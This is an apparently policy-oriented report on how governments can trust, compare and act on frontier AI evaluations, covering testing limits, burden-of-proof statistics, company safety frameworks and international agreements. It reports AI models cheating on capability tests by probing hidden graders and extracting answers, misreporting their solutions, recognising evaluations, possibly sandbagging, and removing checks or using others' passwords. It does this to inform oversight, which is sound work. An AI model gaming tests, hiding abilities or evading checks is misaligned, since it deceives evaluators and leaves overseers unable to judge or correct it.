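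Britain could be one of the first places to try this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the UK Accreditation Service could certify assurance firms against requirements that the UK institute helps to write. The Accreditation Service already belongs to the international arrangement for testing laboratories, so other countries would have a familiar reason to accept its judgment. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want domestic firms to assess some uses of AI in critical national infrastructure. If other governments do the same, they will reject each other's auditors for the systems where sharing results would save the most work.

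## What current evaluations cannot establish

Even when an accredited institute tests a model properly, it can only partly answer several questions that country B may have. B may want proof that the model lacks a dangerous ability, or a single figure for how capable it is. It may also want to know how much harm the model would cause, whether the model is more capable than last year's, and whether it will behave in hospitals as it did in the test.

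The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, concluded in February that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a list of research priorities published in July, had over 100 contributors from 13 countries, including developers, government institutes and researchers from China. It describes current tests as "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

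### Ruling out an ability

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on 300 different office networks and the model never gets in. Its success rate is then probably below 1%, but only with the prompts, tools and budget that the evaluator gave it. If a better prompt would get the model into a third of the networks, another thousand runs with the original prompt wouldn't show that. A test result is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. The UK institute described its latest cyber results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

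Nobody knows how far a model's true ability lies above the floor set by its test results, and the distance varies between models. In the joint exercise of 2025, doubling the budget of 2.5 million tokens per attempt produced almost no extra successes. The UK institute still used the 2.5-million-token budget in its cyber tests of early 2026, to keep results comparable. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports that without this limit, the newest models succeeded so often that the institute couldn't calculate how long a task the models could handle. An evaluator who relied on the 2025 finding would have underestimated them.

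Evaluators can test a helpful-only version of a model, give the model better tools, or make small changes to its internal numbers. According to the Singapore Consensus, these methods reduce how much tests underestimate the model's capabilities, but no established method gives a high-confidence estimate of its worst case.

A can also report how the score changed with more tuning. Suppose the model gets into 12% of fresh networks after 10 hours of tuning, 21% after 20 hours and 29% after 40. The model is clearly not at its limit. If the figures were 27%, 29% and 29%, more tuning of the same kind would probably gain little, although another team could still have a better idea.

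*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential safety claims tend to come with the least evidence. A developer may announce that outside experts found its model gave no meaningful help with biological weapons, without publishing the experts' protocol or explaining the threshold for meaningful help. Outsiders could not repeat the key tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, even though it was released with a technical report, a risk assessment and two independent evaluations.

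Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, to make researchers list every such claim and the evidence for it. Researchers would publish the evidence if that were safe, and otherwise show it to approved reviewers in confidence. If they could do neither, they could still mention the result, but couldn't use it to argue that a model is below a threshold. A and B could adopt the same rule for each other's reports. The rule is still a proposal, and it would solve only part of the problem, because B could repeat A's test exactly and get the same underestimate.

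### Getting a single number

A single figure is convenient because a government can compare it with a threshold. One of the best-known examples is METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, and then calculates the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%.

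In June 2026 this method broke down on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests that would mark its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

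| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

A model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how evaluators score cheating. Suppose a model attempts one long task ten times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly three times and cheating five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 40% if evaluators leave those attempts out. Nobody knows how many of the five it could have solved honestly, so an honest model of the same ability might have scored anything from 20% to 70%.

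Leaving the five out assumes that the model would have done as well on them as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. The exclusion also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the middle interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. That was reasonable, but it rested on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

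The best remedy is to repair the loopholes and repeat the test. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, so clearer rules may also help. Searching transcripts can expose cheating, as METR's case shows, but it can't recover the score an honest attempt would have earned. Until someone repairs the test, evaluators should publish all three figures, so that a government with a threshold of 40 hours can see that whether the model crosses it depends on the scoring rule.

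### Predicting harm

The main evidence on how much a model would help a person with laboratory biology comes from an uplift study, a randomised trial published in February 2026. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. Some could use AI models, and the others had only the internet. The core sequence of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with AI and 6.6% of those without.

Those percentages represent 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so chance could easily hide a large effect. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.2 to 2.8, so AI might have cut the success rate by four-fifths or nearly tripled it.

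The researchers also pooled results from the separate tasks in a post-hoc analysis, one they had not planned in advance. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial neither showed a meaningful effect nor ruled one out, but people can quote the first result to play down the danger or the second to raise the alarm.

Results from written tests are more worrying. The Singapore Consensus cites research in which leading models outperformed PhD-level experts at helping with virology laboratory protocols. This is compatible with the trial's result, because a model may know how to fix a failed experiment while a novice doesn't notice the failure or can't carry out the advice. Newer models may also help more than those used in the trial, which were from mid-2025.

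Even a clear result would not show how likely harm is. To cause a disaster, someone would also have to intend it, obtain the materials, avoid detection and use the weapon, and the trial covered none of these steps. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices.

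Larger trials would narrow the range, but detecting even a doubling of the 6.6% rate would take about 640 novices. Scoring every step needs fewer participants, because those who never finish the sequence still provide information. The trial gives some evidence that this works: the interval from the pooled tasks spans a factor of 3.5, compared with about 13 for the complete sequence. The two don't measure quite the same thing, since success on one task isn't success on all of them. Researchers who commit to such an analysis in advance would get a more credible estimate. NIST's November guidance on uplift studies could make trials easier to compare, but it is only a draft.

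The slowness of these trials is harder to fix. Novices need weeks or months to do the laboratory work, and researchers need more time to analyse and publish the results. The published results would always describe models that newer ones had replaced. A standing trial, with trained staff and an approved protocol ready for each major release, would shorten the delay at considerable cost.

### Keeping a yardstick that lasts

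To follow progress, a government needs to give successive models the same test, one that stays hard enough to show differences between them. The UK institute's cyber ranges show how quickly a test can stop being useful. A cyber range is a simulated network, like the office network but larger, that a model attacks in many steps.

| Range | Results reported | Model | Runs in which it succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
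| The Last Ones: a weakly defended company network, 32 steps | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: an industrial control system, 7 steps | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: a hardened company network | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
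| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The May figures come from Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). The rise from three to six could be chance, since there were only ten attempts each time, but the change by December could not.

The institute spent five months on Zero Energy, a hardened cyber range. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), an American security company helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its security design. In earlier ranges, the designers had planted a route for the attacker to find, but they planted none in this one. The institute expected that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did so the first time the institute used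 the range. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," the institute's head, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

The five hours in that headline were the fastest of the 12 runs, and the median was 15.4 hours.

Part of the problem is that ranges are slow to build. In February the institute estimated that the length of cyber task that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which is about how long the institute takes to build one range. Its narrower tasks were also becoming too easy. By May, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding almost every time on the longest ones, which would take a human expert about 12 hours.

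Once every new model solves a range, evaluators can still compare time and cost. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's was nearly three times as fast and cost $168. This comparison is probably the best immediately available remedy, and it needs no new range. But GPT-6 Astra's figures cover only successful runs, so if it didn't finish its slowest runs, its true median time is longer.

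Another remedy is to build ranges with adjustable defences. Evaluators could turn on one protection at a time, so a model that solved the basic version would still face harder ones. Zero Energy ran without a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. Adding security staff, which the range also lacked, would make it harder and more relevant to B's hospitals, though human defenders are expensive and vary in skill.

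When evaluators replace a range, they should run several models on both the old range and the new one. No model in the table has a result on both The Last Ones and Zero Energy. The table therefore shows that models improved, but not by how much.

A test range can also contain faults. In Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. Much like the password in A's readable folder, this gave them a better starting position than the designers had intended, and specialists who had spent months on the design missed it. The fault doesn't explain away the result, because the models still had to invent ways through the remaining defences.

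Coding tests have similar faults. GPT-5.6 Sol could cheat in METR's tasks partly because some of the task environments had bugs. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports exploitable flaws in a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of tasks that an agent performs by typing commands. The task was to make a program faster, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 moved work outside the part of the program that the test measured. A fault like this makes a model look more capable, while a missing file or a scoring error makes it look less capable. Two faulty tests can therefore give conflicting results about whether models have improved.

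A model may also have seen the tasks in training. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite a 2025 index of developer transparency in which no major developer adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and the tests. Private tasks reduce this risk. Reading transcripts has the best record of finding faults in the tasks themselves, as the joint exercises showed. When evaluators find a fault, they need to correct the test, give it a new version number and rerun the older models, so that a change in the test isn't mistaken for a change in the models.

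Even with these repairs, the range would not measure real attacks. The NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The result may overstate the danger to a hospital with a good security team and understate it for one with old, unpatched computers.

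### Trusting what a model does in a test

All these results assume that a model behaves in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. Evaluation awareness undermines that assumption. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes how the company checks whether its models behave as intended. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that each generation of models is better at recognising tests. A newer model may therefore recognise a test that seemed realistic to an older one. Models detect inconsistent replies from their tools, artificial data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a reaction.

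*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models' behaviour in a safety test with their behaviour at comparable moments in real use, taken from anonymised records of OpenAI's coding tool. The test checked whether an agent respects warnings it comes across while working. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, which is the opposite of the usual fear that models behave well only while someone is watching.

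The models' results depended on what they thought the test was for. They succeeded in 61% of attempts when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions planted by an attacker. In the second case, they had probably mistaken the warning for a planted instruction and ignored it. When Hsu and Arnesen tested this directly, telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially in opposite directions.

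The study covers only six models from one company, whose own staff did the research, and its test situations only roughly match real ones. It also examines how models tend to behave, not what they are able to do. But it shows that evaluators can't correct a test result simply by assuming that the model is less safe than it looked.

A different result came from peralice, who put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added one line telling it that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result needn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also gave the model a hint about what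 the benchmark measured.

For dangerous-capability tests, the bigger worry is that a model will recognise the test and sandbag, or fail on purpose. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, describes a 2026 report in which Anthropic says models could do this on human instructions or by their own choice. A model might do so to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic also thinks its models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. Anthropic is warning about what could happen and does not claim to have found its models hiding a dangerous ability.

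Some Chinese models, like some American ones, can detect when they are being evaluated. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The most direct remedy is a more realistic test. OpenAI builds some simulations from real conversations, but a model may still notice if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers. Tests also become less convincing as models improve, so evaluators have to keep updating them. It is better to compare a model's behavior in the test with its behavior in real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, because this measures the gap instead of assuming that it has closed. OpenAI has begun to track this gap. But an outside institute would need the developer's records, and the method works only for situations that arise in ordinary use. Those records would not show how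 a model with its safeguards removed behaves when a customer asks it to attack a hospital.

Evaluators can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, and the Network asks them to report any they find. Hsu and Arnesen found such remarks in 57% to 84% of test attempts, depending on the model, but also in 5% to 24% of real cases, where the model was wrong. The remarks are therefore informative but far from conclusive. A model can also recognise a test without writing it down, and the Network considers measuring this silent awareness an open research problem. Sometimes evaluators should draw no conclusion. According to the Singapore Consensus, after Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was in a test, the outside evaluator Apollo Research decided that its tests could not offer reliable evidence about how well the model's behaviour matched its developer's intentions.

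Hsu and Arnesen's experiment suggests an easier check, in which A would run the office-network test several times and give the model a different purpose each time, such as training security staff or checking whether it obeys instructions. If the model gets into 30% of the networks whatever the stated purpose, B can be somewhat more confident in the figure. If the results range from 10% to 45%, A should report the whole range and treat the top as the better guide to ability. Nobody has yet shown that this catches a model that hides its ability whatever purpose it is given. Further training on examples of the task, which A can do at the second access level, is a stronger check on sandbagging, but it can't rule it out either.

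OpenAI also uses auditing agents, AI systems with large computing budgets that search for ways to make another model misbehave. According to Infobae, these agents found models that used other people's passwords, removed checks that blocked their progress and invented records. The audits clearly find real problems, but nobody knows how many they miss. A model that can recognise a human evaluator's test may also recognise an automated one.

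Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would have noticed anything worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. Fable 5.2 is a small example of how apparent good behaviour can mislead. It seemed almost entirely honest across most of peralice's tests, and when graders flagged some of its answers, peralice at first blamed the graders. A closer look showed that the numbers the model said its solutions used were different from the ones in its code. An evaluator can catch that by reading the code. But METR says evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell a well-behaved model from one that has learned to evade monitoring, and the usual test before release doesn't provide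 that access.

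## Linking results to commitments

Even with these limits, country B has to decide what its hospitals may do. If nobody has agreed on what must happen after a score of 30%, the model will probably go on sale while the developer and B's ministers argue. A commitment made before the test can prevent this if it is specific enough that two officials with the same result would make the same decision.

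### The parts of a working link

Such a commitment needs seven parts. The table shows how B might write them for the office-network test.

| Part | What B could write | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Action is due if the model can break into at least 20% of small office networks | Each side picks a level after seeing the score |
| Test | The agreed protocol, on new networks, with the model's safeguards off | The developer offers a quiz on network security instead |
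| Rule for uncertain results | The model counts as above the threshold until a test shows that it is below | A short, inconclusive test changes nothing |
| Decision-maker | B's health regulator | Every agency waits for another to act |
| Deadline | Ten working days after the result, and before release | Hospitals install the model first |
| Action | Hospitals may use the model only with network monitoring and limited access to records | The developer decides which measures are enough |
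| Check | Inspectors visit a sample of hospitals within three months | Nobody finds out whether the hospitals complied |

B has to set the 20% by judging how capable a model may be before the danger to hospitals calls for extra safeguards. Statistics can't determine that level, and other governments may judge differently. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments set out to define the point at which an advanced model's risks would be severe without mitigation. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no single set of thresholds that everyone accepts. It recommends combining capability tests with an analysis of likely attackers and an estimate of the damage.

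### When the result is uncertain

Suppose the model gets into 3 of 10 networks. Its score is above the threshold, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. The true rate could easily be 10% or 50%, so B's decision depends on who bears the burden of proof.

If the developer bears the burden of proof, B acts unless the test shows that the rate is below 20%. Three successes don't show that, so B acts. If B bears the burden, B acts only if the test shows that the rate is above 20%. Three successes don't show that either, so B does nothing.

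Even ten failures in a row wouldn't clear the model. A model with a true rate of 20% fails on any one network 80% of the time, so it has an 11% chance of failing on all ten (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). To show at 95% confidence that the rate is below 20%, evaluators need a run of failures that such a model would produce less than 5% of the time:

0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055, and 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 0.044

Fourteen failures in a row are therefore enough, but only if each attempt is on a different network, the attempts are independent and the elicitation is adequate. If the evaluators think better prompts could raise the success rate by half, they need to show the measured rate is below about 13%, which takes 21 failures in a row.

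The table shows what other results would establish. It uses one-sided tests at 95% confidence, because each burden of proof concerns only one direction.

| Networks attempted | Successes that show a rate below 20% | Unclear | Successes that show a rate above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None possible | 0 to 4 | 5 or more |
| 14 | 0 | 1 to 5 | 6 or more |
| 40 | 0 to 3 | 4 to 12 | 13 or more |
| 100 | 0 to 13 | 14 to 27 | 28 or more |

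The burden of proof also affects how much testing a developer wants. If the developer has to show that its model is below the threshold, it benefits from a longer test, which gives even a fairly weak model a better chance of passing. A model with a true rate of 5% has a 49% chance of passing with 14 networks and an 86% chance with 40. If B has to show that the model is above the threshold, the developer benefits from a shorter test. A model with a true rate of 30% would avoid action 85% of the time with 10 networks and 30% of the time with 100.

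Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, contrasts two positions. Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, and recommends tests that would leave them in no doubt, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety.

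B could base its decision on costs. Suppose extra safeguards would cost its hospitals €2 million. Without them, a model above the threshold would cause an average of €20 million in damage, allowing for the chance that nobody misuses it. If the safeguards would prevent all that damage, they are worth buying when the probability that the model is above the threshold exceeds 10%. For an official with no prior opinion about the true rate, that probability is about 9% after ten failures and 32% after one success in ten. B should therefore buy the safeguards after a single success. The costs are guesses, but officials can debate them before the test, when nobody knows whom the result will favour.

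An unclear result could also trigger a mild, temporary action. After three successes in ten, B might require monitoring for 20 working days while A tests 30 more networks, and keep the requirement if the combined result is still unclear. The evaluators should fix the number of extra rounds in advance, because a dangerous model is more likely to pass by luck if they can keep testing until it does.

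### Company frameworks

Most existing commitments to act on test results come from developers. Leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, promising to set their own risk thresholds and to explain how they would respond if a model crossed one. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds.

The resulting frameworks consist largely of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls if-then commitments, under which a company takes a stated precaution if a model reaches a stated capability. The frameworks commonly require a capability test before the company adds safeguards and an analysis of the remaining risk afterwards. In 2025 several developers announced that they couldn't rule out that further tests would show that a new model had crossed a threshold. A company that adds safeguards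 on that basis takes on the burden of proof.

OpenAI did much the same with GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, according to Reuters, it announced that it couldn't rule out the unreleased model reaching Critical, a level in its framework for severe cyber risk, and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical designation, its first. Two days later it began releasing the model, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. The link between results and commitments had a threshold, a rule for uncertainty and an action, but OpenAI defined and applied all three itself.

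The same ability can have different consequences at different companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares two models released in April 2026. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, the level below Critical, added safeguards and started a trusted access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview triggered no protocol under Anthropic's policy, which had no cyber threshold. Yet Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's company-network range in 6 of 10 runs, compared with only 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

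That comparison overstates the gap between the models, since Mythos Preview's April figure was 3. But the smaller gap makes the problem with the frameworks clearer, because the results around the time of release were practically the same and only one crossed a company threshold.

Frameworks also differ in who decides whether a model can proceed. At Nvidia, a model with the highest risk score needs approval from an independent committee, such as the company's own AI ethics committee. Anthropic's earlier policy gave the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, according to the passages collected in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They had to inform the board and a separate trust before going ahead, but the passages don't mention a veto for either body. The model had to be "sufficiently below" the threshold, so the people with most to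 gain from the release decided how to treat uncertain results.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The company's reasoning is understandable, because a careful developer that stops alone may lose ground to a less careful one. But a government can no longer predict what Anthropic will do from a test result alone, because that also depends on how well its rivals are doing. The change fits poorly with the promise in Seoul, which made no exception for competition.

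### The European Union's powers

The European Union can legally require developers to act on test results. Since August 2026 the European Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to test a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and to demand the access needed for testing. If a test raises serious concern about a large-scale risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

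Under the AI Act's Code of Practice, each developer defines its own levels of risk, at least partly in terms of what its model can do. The Act itself doesn't set a success rate like B's 20%. The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation, much like the lower limit of 13% in the hospital example. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable and sends the AI Office a report by the time the model goes on sale. Developers must report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the type of harm.

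Two developers could therefore set different thresholds for the same ability and both follow the Code, unless the AI Office objected. Developers also don't need the AI Office's approval before release, so hospitals may already be using a model when the Commission makes its first decision. A late decision still helps if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can switch off access. But if the developer has published the model's weights, a recall can't remove the copies people have already downloaded, so the decision has to come before release to be of much use.

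### The White House Accord

The accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed with President Trump in September 2026 has no legal force. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding". It commits the companies to find and fix safety problems, but as Lee and Hedlin note in Delo, it sets no deadlines for reporting them, and the companies have no duty to tell even their own regulators.

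The accord appears to assume that the companies will do most of the testing. Lee and Hedlin think it is still unclear whether any government body would confirm the results or have the computing power to run its own tests. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is working on how companies should report breaches and other incidents, but it is not a regulator. If a company found that its model could break into 30% of office networks, its auditor and a committee of its board might find out while B's government did not. Lee and Hedlin want the White House to publish its current testing framework and make it binding, or to work with Congress on a law.

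### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have agreed on a way to talk about AI, but not yet on what either must do after a test. Their first AI dialogue was part of a round of trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit later that month, their presidents agreed to set up the channel for AI incidents and to hold another round in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump told reporters afterwards that the United States would not slow down or open its technology to China.

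The channel still needs most of the seven parts. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government first needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. The two governments must then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent that gets into computer systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The OpenAI agent that got into the Australian health portal would have met Triolo's trigger but probably not Chan's.

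Model testing was on the US-China agenda for November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Gilad Abiri, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), argues that they should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. A shared answer would be more useful to other countries than a hotline, because a hotline helps only after something has gone wrong.

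Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account, reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more broadly for AI to remain under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

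The American and Chinese governments scheduled their official round of AI talks for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. There appears to be no public account of what the talks produced. Until there is one, other governments can't count on any shared American and Chinese rule about testing.

### The Paris Declaration

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed in Paris on 9 November 2026, is the broadest recent statement on evaluation. It commits them to a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks. They agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. This could help B directly, because two reports in the same format are much easier to compare.

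Developers also commit to building ways to restrict, pause or shut down their models, including during training and internal use. But the declaration doesn't specify which results would require them to use these controls, set deadlines or name a body to settle disagreements. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

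| | Signed | Did not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Network | Canada, France, Japan, United Kingdom | Australia, European Union, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, United States |
| Other governments | Bahrain, Finland, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone | China, Germany and India, among others |
| Companies in the White House Accord | Anthropic, OpenAI | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI |
| Other companies | Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Synthesia | All Chinese developers |

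The list of signatories doesn't show why the others are missing. Some may have refused, and others may not have been invited. The declaration gives the Network a role in making results more comparable, but six of the Network's ten members haven't signed it. The two governments with the most leading developers haven't signed it either, so the signatories would have to rely on the companies' own promises for most of the models they worry about.

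Set side by side, the five mechanisms differ most in who decides and who checks.

| Mechanism | Who decides after a worrying result | What can follow | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | The company's leaders | Safeguards, limited access or a delay | Mostly the company |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | The developer, then the Commission if it steps in | Safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The AI Office, with fines |
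| White House Accord | The company | The company fixes the problem | A board committee and an outside auditor |
| US–China dialogue | Each government | One government may notify the other of an incident | Nobody yet |
| Paris Declaration | Developers and national authorities | Publication, and possibly a pause or shutdown | Independent evaluators, where appropriate |

### Proposals for binding links

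Some proposals for tying test results more closely to commitments wouldn't need a new international body. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a "release gate", under which a national regulator uses independent tests to decide whether a developer may release a high-risk model. If the tests don't show that the model is acceptably safe, the regulator can demand more tests, more safeguards or further training. The burden of proof is on the developer, who must meet it before release. A country could adopt such a rule for models on sale there, whatever other countries decide.

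Lee and Hedlin describe a Chinese framework for open-weight models, which the developer Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI are preparing. Green-zone models are safe to publish in full. Yellow-zone models need a gradual release, starting with vetted researchers. The developer suspends release of red-zone models until a review is complete. The yellow zone is useful for uncertain results. For example, a model that got into 3 of 10 networks could go there while evaluators tested it further.

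Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty. States would agree on a computing power threshold, and anyone training a model above it would have to accept audits of the model and of the developer's information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable, a power the present Network lacks. The treaty would still need a numerical definition of "unacceptable" and a rule for uncertain results to keep the institutes from arguing over every model.

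The treaty starts with computing power because a government can measure it before a model exists, but can test for dangerous abilities only afterwards. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of arithmetic. The EU's extra duties apply above 10²⁵ FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues found that proposals for international agreements mostly start lower, between 10²¹ and 10²⁵. By Belfield's estimates, GPT-2, a 2019 model, used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵, so the lowest proposed threshold would have covered GPT-2. One proposal would also ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the estimate for GPT-4.

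The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, so more of the models that a fixed threshold was meant to cover gradually fall below it. Some researchers want to review the threshold every few months. A sensible treaty would use computing power to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide what happens next.

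Belfield also proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The agency would monitor whether each country's own rules for advanced AI met a common standard, and would help countries share in the technology's benefits. It could grow out of the existing network of institutes, starting with joint evaluations and later trying out inspections of data centres. Auditors might also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips, since a chip that didn't respond in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

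Belfield would give countries a reason to join by letting them import the most advanced chips only if the agency had certified their rules. This restriction could be effective because many steps in making the chips each depend on one to three companies, while the controlled nuclear goods each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The plan looks harder to carry out now than it did in 2024. The United States already restricts chip sales to China because the two countries are rivals, and it tightened those restrictions again on 16 November 2026. According to Bessent, China is ordering few of the chips it is allowed to buy because it is developing its own. He thinks China's chips are many years behind, but the closer they get, the less the promise of imports would persuade China to accept inspections.

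### Objections to binding commitments

One objection to binding commitments is that test results are too weak as evidence to justify them. A test can underestimate a model, as the previous section explained, but it can also raise a false alarm. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's point that a model that answers biology questions well may not be able to help a non-expert make a weapon. Halting development under a treaty because of such a result would be a drastic step with little justification.

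This is a good argument against drastic, permanent actions, but a much weaker one against modest ones. A government without a threshold still has to decide whether to allow the model, with the same weak evidence and fewer rules. B can match the action to the evidence by requiring monitoring after an unclear result and restricting the model only after a second test or a realistic trial confirms the danger. It can also give each threshold an expiry date, so that hospitals don't have to follow a number from 2026 in 2030 merely because nobody revised it.

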